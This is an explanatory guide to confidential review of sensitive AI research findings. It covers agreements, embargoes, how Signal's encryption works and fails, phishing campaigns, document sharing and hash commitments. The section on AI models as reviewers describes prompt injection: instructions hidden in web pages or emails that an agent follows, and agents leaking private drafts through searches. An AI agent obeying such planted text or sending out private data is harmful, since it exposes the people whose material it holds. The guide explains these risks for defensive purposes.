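
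The law also limits what a confidentiality agreement can keep secret. A court can order a reviewer to testify, and many countries protect people who report crimes to the authorities. A fair agreement should state these limits. It should also leave the reviewer free to say that she does not endorse the work, because otherwise an author could silence the most likely critics of a weak paper by having them sign the agreement as reviewers.

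Conjecture thought that trust between organisations depended mostly on reputation, because a leaker in such a small field would be known for it forever. Reputation also deters individuals who want to keep working in the field, but it is a weaker deterrent for someone who is leaving or who believes that exposing the secret would be a public service. For a modest finding, a clear exchange of messages is probably enough. For the training trick, a short signed agreement is worth the trouble, and an author who would rely on it in court should have a lawyer check it.

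### Embargoes

An embargo is a promise to keep information secret until an agreed date or event. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw, then publish whether or not it is fixed. The deadline stops the company from delaying forever, so the researcher knows the work will eventually be published.

A fixed deadline for publishing works well when somebody can fix the problem in the time allowed. One forum writer imagined telling the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about a pandemic danger and hearing that the agency had been working on pandemic prevention for decades and would not finish soon. Publishing after 90 days would then warn nobody who could act in time. A prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards suits a fixed deadline, because the chatbot's developer can usually block the prompt. The faster training method is more like the pandemic case,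 because no company can release a patch that makes it harmless.

For the trick, the end date should therefore require a new decision, not trigger automatic publication. The six-month review date suggested earlier would work. The author and reviewers also need to agree on what happens if nobody acts by then. A dangerous method could be disclosed because the duty of confidentiality lapsed while the author was ill, but extending the duty indefinitely would make a temporary restriction permanent through neglect. A reasonable compromise is to extend it once, for three months, and to name someone who will decide if the author cannot be reached.

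Some events should end the embargo early. If another team publishes the method, reviewers need to protect only any details that team left out. If the method only seemed to work because of a bug, reviewers should be free to say so, because other researchers could waste months on the same mistake. A rumour should not release reviewers from the embargo, because confirming or correcting it would give strangers more reliable information.

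### Terms to settle before sending anything

The author and reviewer can set out the main terms in one page of plain language. The reviewer should agree to them in writing before the author sends any part of the finding. For the training trick, the terms could be as follows.

1. **What the promise covers.** The reviewer keeps secret the method, the code, the results and the fact that a large gain may exist. She may say that she is reviewing an unpublished paper. The promise does not cover what she knew already, as shown by her dated summary, or anything the law requires or entitles her to report.
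2. **Who else may know.** Nobody else may, including students, assistants, partners and employers, unless the author agrees first and adds the person to the access list. The reviewer tells the author immediately if she lets something slip, and the author promises not to punish an honest mistake.
3. **Where the material is kept.** The reviewer uses one named device and makes no other copies. She does not put the material in a shared folder, a work account or an online AI tool. When the review ends she deletes the files and her notes and confirms that she has done so, though the author has to take her word for it.
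4. **When the duty ends.** The author and reviewers reconsider after six months, with one possible extension of three months. The duty ends earlier for anything that another team publishes, and for the whole finding if it proves to be a mistake. The reviewer asks before starting any closely related work in the meantime.
5. **Who decides on publication.** The author and reviewers vote, and the agreement states how large a majority they need. Those who lose the vote accept the result, and nobody publishes alone. If the author dies or disappears, a named substitute takes over the author's vote and the access list.

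## How end-to-end encryption works and what it leaves exposed

An agreement binds the reviewer who signs it, but strangers can still get hold of the training trick while it travels between her and the author. If the author emails the code, staff at either email company could read it, as could anyone who broke into the company's servers or obtained the emails through a court order. End-to-end encryption prevents all of them from reading the code. It doesn't protect the endpoints, which are the devices and accounts where the two people read the text, and attackers now concentrate on those.

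### Encryption in transit and end-to-end encryption

Encryption scrambles text so that only someone with the right key, which is a secret number, can read it. Most email and workplace chat services encrypt text in transit. The author's and reviewer's laptops each share a different key with the service. The service unscrambles each message when it arrives, stores it in a form its own computers can read, and scrambles it again for delivery. A stranger on the same Wi-Fi network can't read the messages, but the company running the service can search the text, hand it over or have it stolen.

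With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the service can't read the messages it passes on. Signal, a free messaging app run by a nonprofit, encrypts every chat and call this way. WhatsApp uses the same protocol. Telegram encrypts ordinary chats only in transit, though many people think it is equally private. Its users have to start a "secret chat" to get end-to-end encryption.

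The two devices need a shared key that the service doesn't know, but everything they send each other goes through the service. Cryptographers solved this problem in the 1970s with a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

### Agreeing on a key in public

The simplest version uses remainders. Everyone, including any eavesdropper, knows a prime number p and a starting number g, such as p = 23 and g = 5.

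1. The author picks a secret number, 6, and works out 5⁶ = 15,625. Dividing by 23 leaves a remainder of 8, which the author sends.
2. The reviewer picks the secret number 15. Dividing 5¹⁵ by 23 leaves 19, which she sends back.
3. The author raises 19 to the power of 6 and divides by 23. The remainder is 2.
4. The reviewer raises 8 to the power of 15 and divides by 23. The remainder is also 2.

Both get 2 because both worked out the remainder of 5⁹⁰, one as (5¹⁵)⁶ and the other as (5⁶)¹⁵. The 2 is their shared key, which neither of them sent.

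An eavesdropper knows 23, 5, 8 and 19, and needs one of the secret numbers. With numbers this small, trial and error is enough. Divided by 23, the first six powers of 5 leave remainders of 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8, so the sixth attempt matches the 8 and reveals the author's secret number, 6. Real systems use huge numbers because a computer can still raise them to a power almost instantly, while nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out the power from the remainder. Signal uses a variant based on elliptic curves, with numbers of up to 77 digits. The best known attack on it takes roughly 2¹²⁵ steps, which would take a machine performing a trillion steps a second more than a billion billion years.

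### First contact on Signal

In the example above, the author can't encrypt anything until the reviewer, who might be asleep, sends her number. *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* (Kret and Schmidt, 2023) describes how Signal avoids this wait. The reviewer's phone prepares several pairs of keys in advance, each with a private half that stays on the phone and a public half that it uploads to Signal's server. One pair is her long-term identity key. Another is a "signed prekey", which her phone replaces about every week or month. The rest are one-time prekeys, each for a single new conversation.

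When the author first writes to her, the author's phone downloads a set of these public keys and checks her signatures on them. It then creates a temporary key pair and does up to four key exchanges:

- the author's identity key with her signed prekey;
- the temporary key with her identity key;
- the temporary key with her signed prekey;
- the temporary key with one of her one-time prekeys, if the server has any left.

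The phone combines the results and a further secret, designed to resist quantum computers, into a single key. The exchanges that use identity keys tie the conversation to those two accounts. The temporary and one-time keys keep protecting it afterwards, because both phones delete the private halves after use. Someone who recorded the first message and seized the reviewer's phone a year later would not find everything needed to recreate the key.

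The design also gives both people some deniability. Either could forge a transcript using only their own keys, so a leaked transcript contains no mathematical proof that it is real. That helps a little if someone is accused of saying something embarrassing, but it hardly protects the training trick, because a company could run the leaked code to see whether it works.

### A new key for every message

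Signal encrypts every message with a different key, because if the phones kept using that first key, anyone who copied it could read the whole conversation. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) describes the method in full. The method is named after the ratchet, a gear that turns only one way.

Each phone stores a number called a chain key. To send a message, the author's phone puts the chain key through a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. This produces a key for that one message and a new chain key, and the phone can then delete the old keys. The reviewer's phone does the same calculation when the message arrives. A thief who copies today's chain key can't work out yesterday's, so messages recorded in transit before the theft stay unreadable, a property called forward secrecy.

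The thief could still run the chain forwards and read everything sent from then on. The phones prevent this by also attaching new Diffie–Hellman values to their messages. Each time the conversation changes direction, they do another key exchange and mix the result into the chain. A thief who only listens after copying the keys doesn't know the new secret numbers and so loses access once the author and reviewer have exchanged a few replies, a property called post-compromise security.

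Both protections have limits. Forward secrecy protects recordings of encrypted traffic, but not the readable messages stored on the phone, so someone who unlocks the reviewer's phone can read every message she has kept. Perrin and colleagues also warn that forward secrecy fails if an attacker can recover deleted keys from the phone's storage. After a key theft, the conversation becomes secure again only if the thief does nothing but listen. A thief who uses the stolen keys to impersonate the reviewer, or who still controls her phone, can keep reading messages. Perrin and colleagues advise anyone who suspects this to replace the keys or device immediately.

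Researchers have examined this method more thoroughly than almost any other in private messaging, and they still found mistakes recently. Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026), in *Automated formal analysis of Signal’s Double Ratchet*, used proof software to check the complete method, including how it handles messages that arrive out of order. They proved that conversations recover after a compromise, but found three weaknesses in forward secrecy. Two were in Signal's main software, and the third was only in the written specification. An attacker could send "None", a programming term for an empty value, in place of a public key, and software that followed the specification exactly would skip the key exchange and use a key anyone could calculate. Signal has fixed all three weaknesses, though an author and reviewer benefit from such fixes only if they install updates.

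### Protection against future quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could recover Diffie–Hellman's secret numbers from the public ones. No known machine is large enough, but an intelligence agency can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them if one is built. Signal's *Quantum Resistance and the Signal Protocol* (Kret, 2023) reports forecasts for such a machine ranging from a couple of years to more than 30, with the middle of the range at about five to ten years.

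Signal made its first change in September 2023. When a chat begins, the phones now also agree on a secret using CRYSTALS-Kyber, a method based on a problem that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. They mix this secret with the Diffie–Hellman results, so an attacker has to break both methods. Signal kept Diffie–Hellman because the newer kind of method has had less testing. During a US government competition to choose quantum-resistant standards, for example, somebody found a way to attack one of the candidates with an ordinary computer.

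The 2023 change protected only the start of a conversation. An attacker with a quantum computer who copied the keys midway could have followed every later key exchange, so the conversation would never have become secure again. Apple dealt with this in iMessage in early 2024, according to the security company Quarkslab. Signal followed in October 2025, when *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025) announced a second ratchet that runs beside the existing one. Signal calls the combination the Triple Ratchet.

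The main difficulty was the size of the new public keys, which take up 1,184 bytes each, compared with 32 for the old kind. That is a lot to attach to every text message, so the phones send the key in small pieces along with ordinary messages, and add spare pieces so that the recipient can rebuild it even if some get lost. Signal also learned from simulations that changing keys as fast as possible was a mistake, because phones had to store more unused keys and a single break-in then exposed more messages.

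Kret and Schmidt acknowledge that Signal's way of confirming who is at the other end is still not safe against an attacker who has a quantum computer during the conversation. None of this matters very much for the training trick, since other researchers will probably have found the method or replaced it with a better one within ten years. It matters more for a finding about pathogens, which could stay dangerous for decades.

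### Safety numbers and the fake-key attack

Diffie–Hellman lets the author establish a shared secret with someone, but it does not verify that this person is the reviewer. Suppose an attacker controls the server and intercepts the 8 and the 19 from the earlier example. The attacker picks the secret number 3, calculates that 5³ leaves a remainder of 10, and sends 10 to both the author and the reviewer.

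The author raises 10 to the power of 6, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 6, as the key. The attacker gets the same key by doing this with 8 to the power of 3. The reviewer uses 10 to the power of 15 and gets a key of 5, which the attacker matches with 19 to the power of 3. The attacker can now unscramble each of the author's messages with the first key, read it, scramble it again with the second and pass it on, while both phones show a working encrypted chat.

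Kret and Schmidt say that two people who never compare identity keys have no cryptographic guarantee of who they are talking to. Signal makes the comparison easier by turning the two identity keys into a 60-digit safety number. Both phones display the same number unless someone is carrying out the fake-key attack, which makes the numbers differ because each phone combines its owner's key with the attacker's.

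The author and reviewer can scan the code from each other's screens when they meet, or read the digits aloud on a call. They shouldn't send the digits in the chat they are checking, because the attacker could alter them there. Software can now imitate voices and faces, which makes a call weaker evidence than it used to be. For the training trick, it is worth meeting in person if they can.

Signal also shows a notice when a contact's safety number changes. Usually the person has a new phone or has reinstalled the app, but somebody else may have registered their phone number. The author should use another channel to find out which happened before sending more code. Even a matching safety number doesn't reveal an extra device that an attacker has linked to the reviewer's real account, because all linked devices share the account's identity key.

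### Group chats and Messaging Layer Security

In a Signal group, each member's phone creates a sending key and passes it to the other members through the one-to-one encryption described above. The phone then encrypts each message once, and the server delivers copies. Encrypting a separate copy for every member would become slow as the group grows. When someone leaves, the remaining members' phones make new sending keys.

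Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, is designed for larger groups. It places members at the bottom of a tree in which each pair shares a key, each pair of pairs shares another, and so on up to a single key for the whole group. To replace compromised keys, a member changes only those on the path from their own place to the top. In a group of a thousand, that takes about ten encrypted updates rather than one for each of the other 999 members.

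This efficiency makes no difference to a review panel of five. The membership list matters more, because both systems let everyone on it decrypt the messages, including anyone who shouldn't be there. An author can avoid this problem by using a separate one-to-one chat with each reviewer, which also keeps the reviewers from hearing each other's opinions too early.

### What the encryption doesn't cover

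Encryption hides what people write but not all the metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when. A messaging company usually has to hold messages on a server until the recipient comes online, as PQShield's *Diving into Signal's New Post-Quantum Protocol* explains, so it has to know where to deliver them. Signal keeps very little metadata. When a US grand jury demanded data on two Signal users in 2016, the company could supply only the dates when one account was created and last connected. Since 2018, Signal has also hidden the sender's identity from its own server for most messages. Other services keep more metadata. Even with Signal, an internet provider or employer can still see that somebody's device is connecting to the service.

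Metadata could partly reveal a finding about AI training. If an independent researcher starts exchanging long messages every night with a specialist in training methods, an observer could guess that the researcher has found something and roughly what it is about.

Backups can also expose end-to-end encrypted messages. Signal's optional online backups, introduced in 2025, are encrypted with a recovery key that only the user holds, but anyone who gets that key and takes over the account can download the whole history. With some other apps, the storage company can read cloud backups unless the user changes a setting. A reviewer who deletes a chat may also still have a copy in an earlier backup of her whole phone.

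An infected or captured device exposes everything its owner can read. *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025), a report by Google's threat researchers, describes how hacking groups gained access to Signal messages without breaking any encryption. Russian and Belarusian groups used programs that copied Signal's message files from Windows computers and Android phones. One Russian group also helped soldiers link the Signal accounts on phones captured in Ukraine to the group's own computers.

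The attackers could do this because Signal lets people use one account on several devices. *Signal finally makes using multiple Android devices much easier* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Signal let users link additional phones, with the option to copy over their message history and the last 45 days of media. Every linked device is one more endpoint to protect, and the terms for the training trick allow the reviewer only one.

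Screenshots are the simplest way to copy a private message, and software can now take them automatically. Microsoft's Recall, a feature of some Windows computers, takes regular pictures of the screen and makes them searchable. In May 2025 Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default to keep messages out of Recall. The block also made the app harder to use for some people with screen readers. An AI assistant that operates a computer for its owner can also read whatever is on the screen, and may send it to the company that runs the model. Blocking screenshots doesn't stop a reviewer from photographing the screen with a phone or pasting code from a message into a chatbot.

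### Three failures

#### A journalist in the wrong group, March 2025

In March 2025 senior US officials used a Signal group to discuss air strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, and somebody had inadvertently added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor-in-chief of The Atlantic. The magazine published its first article about the chat on March 24, nine days after the strikes, according to Just Security's *Questions Lawmakers Should Ask About Inspector General Report on Signalgate*. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the US Defense Department's internal watchdog, found that the defence secretary had sent details of the attack from his personal phone about two hours before it began. Some of those details matched information the military had classified as secret.

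Signal encrypted every message correctly, but the group's membership list was wrong, so Goldberg received the messages too. The Guardian later reported that the national security adviser had unknowingly saved Goldberg's number in his phone under a colleague's name. Checking safety numbers with each member would probably have caught the mistake, because Goldberg would have answered instead of the colleague.

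#### The TeleMessage breach, May 2025

TeleMessage sold altered versions of Signal and other apps to organisations that have to keep records, including parts of the US government. Its version of Signal exchanged messages normally with Signal users but also sent a copy of every message to an archive. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a hacker had broken into TeleMessage's systems in about 20 minutes and taken the contents of some messages, along with officials' names and contact details.

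The vulnerability in this case was the extra copy. The company had advertised end-to-end encryption through to the customer's archive, but its own server held readable messages. A person using the ordinary Signal app could not tell that the other person was using an archiving version. An author therefore has to ask reviewers which app they use and who installed it, particularly reviewers who work somewhere with strict record-keeping rules, such as a bank or government department.

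#### Phishing of Signal accounts, 2025 and 2026

In phishing, an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to get a victim to hand over access. In February 2025, Google's researchers described one method, in which Russian groups sent fake invitations to Signal group chats with a QR code that, when scanned, linked the attacker's device to the victim's account. New messages then went to both the victim and the attacker, often for a long time before the victim noticed.

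Another method takes over the account completely. In early 2026 a profile named "Signal Support" told German politicians, officials and journalists that their accounts were at risk and asked for their verification codes and PINs. One victim was a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service (Bernhard, *Signal Phishing Attack*, 2026). The attackers had already written to almost 14,000 accounts by January (Reuter, *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen*, 2026). In March the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported thousands of compromised accounts worldwide and stressed that the attackers had not broken the apps' encryption (*Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts*, 2026).

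At first, attackers who took over an account could not see old messages, because Signal doesn't display them on a newly registered phone. By May they were asking victims for backup recovery keys to get around this, as Punto Informatico's *Hacker fingono di essere il supporto Signal per rubare i backup* explained. A victim can generate a new recovery key, but the FBI and CISA's June update, *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), warned that this does not protect a backup the attacker has already downloaded.

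In May, Signal responded to phishing attacks by adding a label stating that it does not verify profile names and an extra warning before users accept a message from a stranger, according to Help Net Security's *Signal responds to phishing attacks with new in-app security warnings* (2026). These changes help users spot a fake support account, but they help less when a message appears to come from someone they know. In November, *Cyberattaques russes* (Loupia, 2026) described a French campaign in which attackers wrote from hacked accounts belonging to people their targets knew. That month, about half a dozen journalists received Signal messages in the name of a German colleague, according to *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger* (Hock, 2026). A link that looked like a video call led to a page designed to add the attackers' device to the victim's Telegram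 account.

In all these attacks, the account's owner let the attacker in. A related scheme, which the FBI has tracked since late 2025, is especially relevant to reviewers. The attackers ask their target to review a draft article or document, but the link opens a request for access to the target's Microsoft or Google account. Changing the password doesn't remove that access, so the victim has to cancel it in the account's security settings, according to SC Media's *FBI warns of sophisticated phishing attacks targeting high-profile individuals*. A genuine request to review the training trick would look much the same, so a sensible reviewer will confirm it by calling the author on a number that didn't come from the message.

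### What disappearing messages do

Signal can automatically delete the messages in a chat after a period that either person chooses. The countdown starts on the sender's phone when they send a message and on the recipient's phone when they read it. This mainly helps by leaving less material for someone who later steals, seizes or breaks into a phone. It also means that people don't have to remember to delete messages, which most people forget to do.

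Disappearing messages don't stop a recipient from remembering a message or copying it before it vanishes, and an attacker who has linked a device to the account can save everything as it arrives. Deletion can also remove messages from the official record while an unauthorized copy survives. Some messages in the Yemen chat had deleted themselves by the time investigators looked, so the DoD Office of Inspector General had to rely partly on the transcript in The Atlantic, which came from someone who should never have had a copy.

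Deletion can also break the law or an employer's rules. The FBI and CISA recommend disappearing messages for sensitive chats, but tell people with work devices to check first whether they must keep records. For the training trick, a one-week timer would be reasonable for discussion, but the signed terms and the access list need to last, so they should be kept outside the disappearing chat. The reviewer's dated summary of her earlier ideas should be kept there too, because the author will want it if a dispute arises.

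### Matching measures to threats

How much encryption helps with the training trick depends on who is trying to get it.

| Threat | How the trick would probably get out | What helps most | What end-to-end encryption adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual leak | A reviewer mentions it to a colleague or forwards a file | Fewer reviewers, clear terms, need to know | Almost nothing |
| Account theft | A reviewer approves a fake request or gives away a code | Confirming requests by another channel, a registration lock, regular checks of linked devices | Protection if someone breaks into the service, but none once the thief is in the account |
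| Employer | A work laptop, archiving app or company account keeps a copy | Personal devices and accounts, and reviewers without conflicts of interest | A lot if both devices are private, nothing if the employer controls one |
| State | An agency records traffic, orders a company to hand over data, or seizes or infects a device | Storing little, prompt updates, long passwords, meeting in person | Strong protection against the first two methods, little against the others |

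The measures against account theft take a few minutes. A registration lock prevents anyone from registering a reviewer's number on a new phone without her PIN. Signal's settings list every linked device, and she can remove any she doesn't recognise. Lupa.cz's *Hackeři jdou po uživatelích Signalu, varuje NÚKIB* reports that the Czech cybersecurity agency recommends both measures and suggests limiting who can find an account by its phone number. An author can reasonably ask every reviewer to do all three before the first file arrives.

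An employer is harder to guard against because it may legitimately control the reviewer's laptop. Signal doesn't protect messages on that laptop from the employer, which is also the party most likely to profit from reading them. Using a private phone solves this technical problem, but the reviewer is still bound by their contract with the employer, and OpenAI researchers have lost their jobs over Signal chats.

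A state that has singled out the author will probably find a way into the author's devices. Google's researchers suggest that iPhone users who fear this turn on Lockdown Mode, which disables features that spyware often exploits. Most AI safety findings don't need this much care. The training trick might, in which case it is better to show the reviewer the code in person on a computer that has never been online.

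Encryption helps least when the people involved are the main risk, as is usual in a small review. The reviewer in the earlier example, with a 2 percent risk each from indiscretion, insecure habits and conflicting interests, had about a 6 percent chance of leaking. If encryption and more careful habits removed the second risk, the chance would still be about 4 percent. Signal is worth installing for that improvement because it is free and takes little effort, but a more secure phone is not a good reason to choose a less discreet reviewer.

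## Reviewing drafts, data and code in private

Signal works well for discussing the training trick, but not for commenting on a forty-page draft or searching a large dataset for leaked test questions. The tools for those tasks differ mainly in who can read the material, who can copy it and how the author can withdraw access.

### Ways to share a draft or dataset

| Method | Who can read the material | Who can copy it | How the author ends access |
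|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shared document, such as Google Docs | Invited people, the company that runs the service, and anyone who breaks into an account | Any reader, since blocking downloads doesn't stop screenshots | Removes the reader's name |
| Encrypted document service, such as CryptPad | Anyone with the link and password | Any reader | Sets a new password or starts a new document |
| Encrypted email | Sender and recipients | Recipients, who have a full copy from the start | Cannot |
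| Meeting in person | People in the room | Anyone who takes notes or photographs | Takes the papers or laptop home |
| Remote viewing of the author's computer | The author and the reviewer | A reviewer who records the screen | Closes the connection |
| Author runs the reviewer's tests | Only the author, while the reviewer sees results | Only the author | Stops running tests |

Ordinary shared documents are the most convenient, because reviewers can attach a comment to the exact sentence they doubt. The author should give each reviewer a separate copy to keep their opinions independent. However, the company running the service can read the draft, and Google, which runs Google Docs, also trains AI models. Google's rules may keep its AI researchers away from customers' documents, but an author who stored the training trick there would be relying on those rules rather than on encryption.

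Encrypted document services offer similar editing without giving the company the key. CryptPad, for example, puts the key in the part of a document's link after the # sign, which web browsers don't send to the server. Anyone who is forwarded the link can read the document, unless the author has also set a password. The reader's browser gets the decryption program from the same server, so whoever controls that server could send one reviewer an altered program that copies the key.

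Encrypted email hides the text and attachments but usually not the addresses or the subject line. With older systems such as PGP, anyone who steals a reviewer's private key can read every saved email encrypted to it, because the key doesn't keep changing as Signal's keys do. Meeting in person avoids these problems and works well for a method short enough to describe in a paragraph. It is less practical for a code review that takes several days or a reviewer on another continent.

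A reviewer can often check data without receiving a copy. Suppose the first reviewer wants to know whether the training data contains test questions. She writes a short program to search for them, the author runs it, and she receives only the number of matches. The author should read the program first, in case it copies private files into the results. She has to trust that the author ran it on the right data and reported the true count, though she can watch on a video call. She can also ask the author to add a few known questions to a copy of the data, to check that the program finds them.

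### Forum posts for chosen readers

Someone who often writes about sensitive ideas needs a way to share each piece with the right people without arranging a new review every time. Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, described this problem in *publishing alignment research and exfohazards*. She blogged to clarify her thinking, get comments and avoid repeating explanations, but increasingly wanted to write about ideas that might help capabilities research. She asked for a platform, or a feature on an existing forum, that would let authors choose who could read each post.

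Leake wanted more than a single list of trusted people, because someone might write a post that senior researchers should see without being entitled to read everything those researchers wrote. She suggested grouping readers by organisation, or treating permission to post on the Alignment Forum as a rough sign of trustworthiness. That permission is better evidence of competence than of discretion, and people who work for AI companies can also have it.

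In the meantime, Leake sent links to unlisted posts to the few people she trusted and felt able to message. Anyone with a link could open the post. Her website later included locked posts that only readers she had chosen could decrypt.

Another forum user sketched a copy of the Alignment Forum on which every post would be encrypted. Each member would publish a public key for RSA, an encryption method, and keep the matching private key on their device. An author would list the keys of the intended readers, and the author's device would encrypt the post before uploading it, so the server would hold only scrambled text. The user wanted it to be as easy to use as Signal, but asked whether somebody with more experience in computer security should build it.

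### Encrypting one document for several readers

The sketch has the author's device encrypt the post with every reader's public key. RSA can't do this directly with a long text, because a key of the size proposed, 4,096 bits, can encrypt only about 450 bytes at a time. Programs that encrypt files for several people therefore use an extra key:

1. The author's device generates a random document key and encrypts the post with it once.
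2. It encrypts the document key separately with each reader's public key. This produces one small packet for each reader.
3. It uploads the encrypted post and all the packets.
4. Each reader's device opens its own packet with the reader's private key, then uses the document key to decrypt the post.

For a 10-megabyte draft and four readers, the server stores one encrypted draft and four packets of 512 bytes each. Adding a fifth reader takes only one more packet, which any existing reader could make because they all have the document key.

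Removing a reader is much less effective. The author can delete the reader's packet, but the reader may have saved the document key or the decrypted draft. If the author encrypts the next version with a new key and makes no packet for the removed reader, she can't read the changes. She can still read everything she saved, even if the author encrypts the old version again.

On an encrypted forum, the packets might also reveal who was reading whose work, and a thief with one member's private key could open every post that member had been allowed to see. Another forum user, who liked Leake's locked posts, worried that a private area for alignment researchers would attract government hackers and that moles could infiltrate the community. Encryption would give some protection against the hackers, but it wouldn't stop a mole from reading posts if the author had chosen them as a reader.

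### AI models as reviewers

A language model can look for bugs in code within minutes, and even a researcher who knows nobody in the field can use one. But the strongest models run on the servers of AI companies, so asking one for a first review of the training trick would send the trick to the companies with the most reason to use it.

End-to-end encryption can't hide text from the company that runs an ordinary chatbot, because the company's server is one of the endpoints and the model needs readable text. Depending on the product and its settings, the company might also store conversations for a long time, train later models on them, or let staff read those that its safety filters flag. A business contract can exclude some of these uses. The terms vary and change, so an author should check the current ones for the exact product before pasting anything into it.

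An author can avoid the provider by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on an offline computer. These models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones, and the largest need expensive hardware, but a weaker model may still find an ordinary programming mistake. Asking it five times is less useful than asking five reviewers, because a model that overlooks something once will often overlook it again.

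Private inference is meant to let people use a large remote model without its operator seeing what they write. The user's device first checks a signed statement from the server's hardware identifying the software running there. It then encrypts the request so that only that server can read it. The hardware is designed to keep out even the operator's own staff, and the server erases the text after answering. Apple introduced a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. In June 2026 it announced a new version of Siri that would also use Google's models and data centres.

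The cryptographer Matthew Green responded to the announcement in *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026). He thought private inference probably keeps the operator from reading people's data, though he found the details of Apple's expanded service vague. He objected that the operator is only a small part of the problem once a model becomes an agent that can search the web and send messages.

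Green imagined an agent arranging a business dinner for six. The agent reads old messages and learns that a guest named Mike is allergic to Sichuan pepper and is having an affair. To find a restaurant, it might send a search engine or another company's model a list of thirty facts about the guests. The company receiving the list would learn things from private messages even though private inference had worked perfectly. An agent reviewing the training trick could make the same mistake. If the author asked whether the method was new, the agent might reveal the whole secret by searching for the unusual order of examples together with the change to the update.

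Strangers can also take control of an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email, which the agent then follows as if they were part of its task. Simon Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. A reviewer who gives an agent the confidential draft and asks it to compare the method with papers on the web gives it all three. Green also worried that a company could program its agents to report what they found in people's files, perhaps because a government required it.

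A reader replied that Green had misunderstood Apple's design and that, as far as the reader could tell, its agents have no access to the public internet. The reader had not kept the sources. If the reader is right, Siri avoids some of the leaks Green described, but his argument still applies to agents with internet access. An author can avoid most of these leaks by turning off web search, memory and connections to other apps, then giving the model only the draft. The model then only reads and answers, and Green found private inference convincing for that use.

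The reviewer's phone needs the same attention. Green noted in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) that companies were adding AI assistants to people's private messaging. The terms suggested earlier forbid the reviewer to put the material into an online AI tool, but she might not realise that a built-in assistant counts as one.

### Proving that a finding existed

An author may want to prove later that a finding existed on a certain date, perhaps to claim credit for it. A cryptographic commitment lets them do this without revealing the finding. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the file or to make two files with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a hash starting with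 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one starting with 185f8db3.

Hashing a short finding by itself is unsafe. Suppose the author describes the training trick in one sentence and publishes the hash. A rival could list 10,000 possible tricks, word each of them in 1,000 ways and hash all ten million sentences, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes. A match would reveal the trick and confirm that the guess was right. The author can prevent this by adding a salt, which is a long random number:

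1. The author's computer generates a random salt, r, of 256 bits.
2. It joins the salt to the file, m, and calculates c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means putting one after the other.
3. The author publishes c or sends it to somebody, and keeps r and m secret.
4. To prove the claim later, the author reveals r and m. Anyone can hash them again and compare the result with c.

A rival who guesses the exact sentence still can't confirm it without guessing the salt, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. The author has to keep the salt and an exact copy of the file, because changing even a comma changes the hash.

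The engineer who already had half the idea could commit to the dated summary of her own work by sending the author a salted hash of it before seeing the training trick. The author would learn nothing about her plans, and she could not add the second ingredient to the summary afterwards. The author should accept only one hash from her, since someone who commits to ten different summaries can later reveal whichever is most convenient.

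Anthropic has used commitments on a much larger scale. By April 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, more than 99 percent of them unpatched. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described some of these flaws only in general terms and published hashes of the detailed documents. They promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the people responsible for the software. They acknowledged that a hash doesn't prove anything about the contents of a file, which could even be empty.

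The company later set up a public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries on November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). By then, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to software maintainers and knew of patches for 629. A new entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds ratings of the flaw's severity after sending the report, and names the software when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then download the hashed file and check it against the hash.

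Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each file, including the project's name, the flaw's location, a description and the steps to reproduce it. It doesn't list a random salt. The descriptions are probably too long and detailed for anyone to guess word for word, but the same format would be risky for a finding that fits in a sentence.

The hashes don't prove when Anthropic made the commitments either. The dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed a hash. An outsider would need a saved copy of the page to show when the hash appeared. The hashes also don't prove that the flaws are real. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without that check.

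Publishing a hash also doesn't force anyone to reveal the file. About three weeks after the ledger opened, Garrity found ten undisclosed entries that were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, also complained that the policy's extensions and exceptions made the real deadline unclear. Anthropic had revealed many more findings by November. An author who promises to open a commitment should name the date and give a copy of the file and salt to someone who can open it if the author doesn't.

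### How zero-knowledge proofs work

A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a hash by showing that a secret has a particular property without revealing anything else about it. For example, the author's secret number in the key exchange was 6, and everyone knows that 5 raised to that power leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The author wants to convince the reviewer that they know the number without telling her what it is.

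1. The author picks a random number from 0 to 21, such as 9, and sends her the remainder of 5⁹, which is 11.
2. The reviewer tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks for the random number. If it lands tails, she asks for the random number plus the secret, minus 22 if the total is 22 or more.
3. On heads, the author answers 9, and she checks that 5⁹ leaves 11. On tails, the author answers 15, and she checks that 5¹⁵ leaves the same remainder as 11 × 8. Both leave 19.

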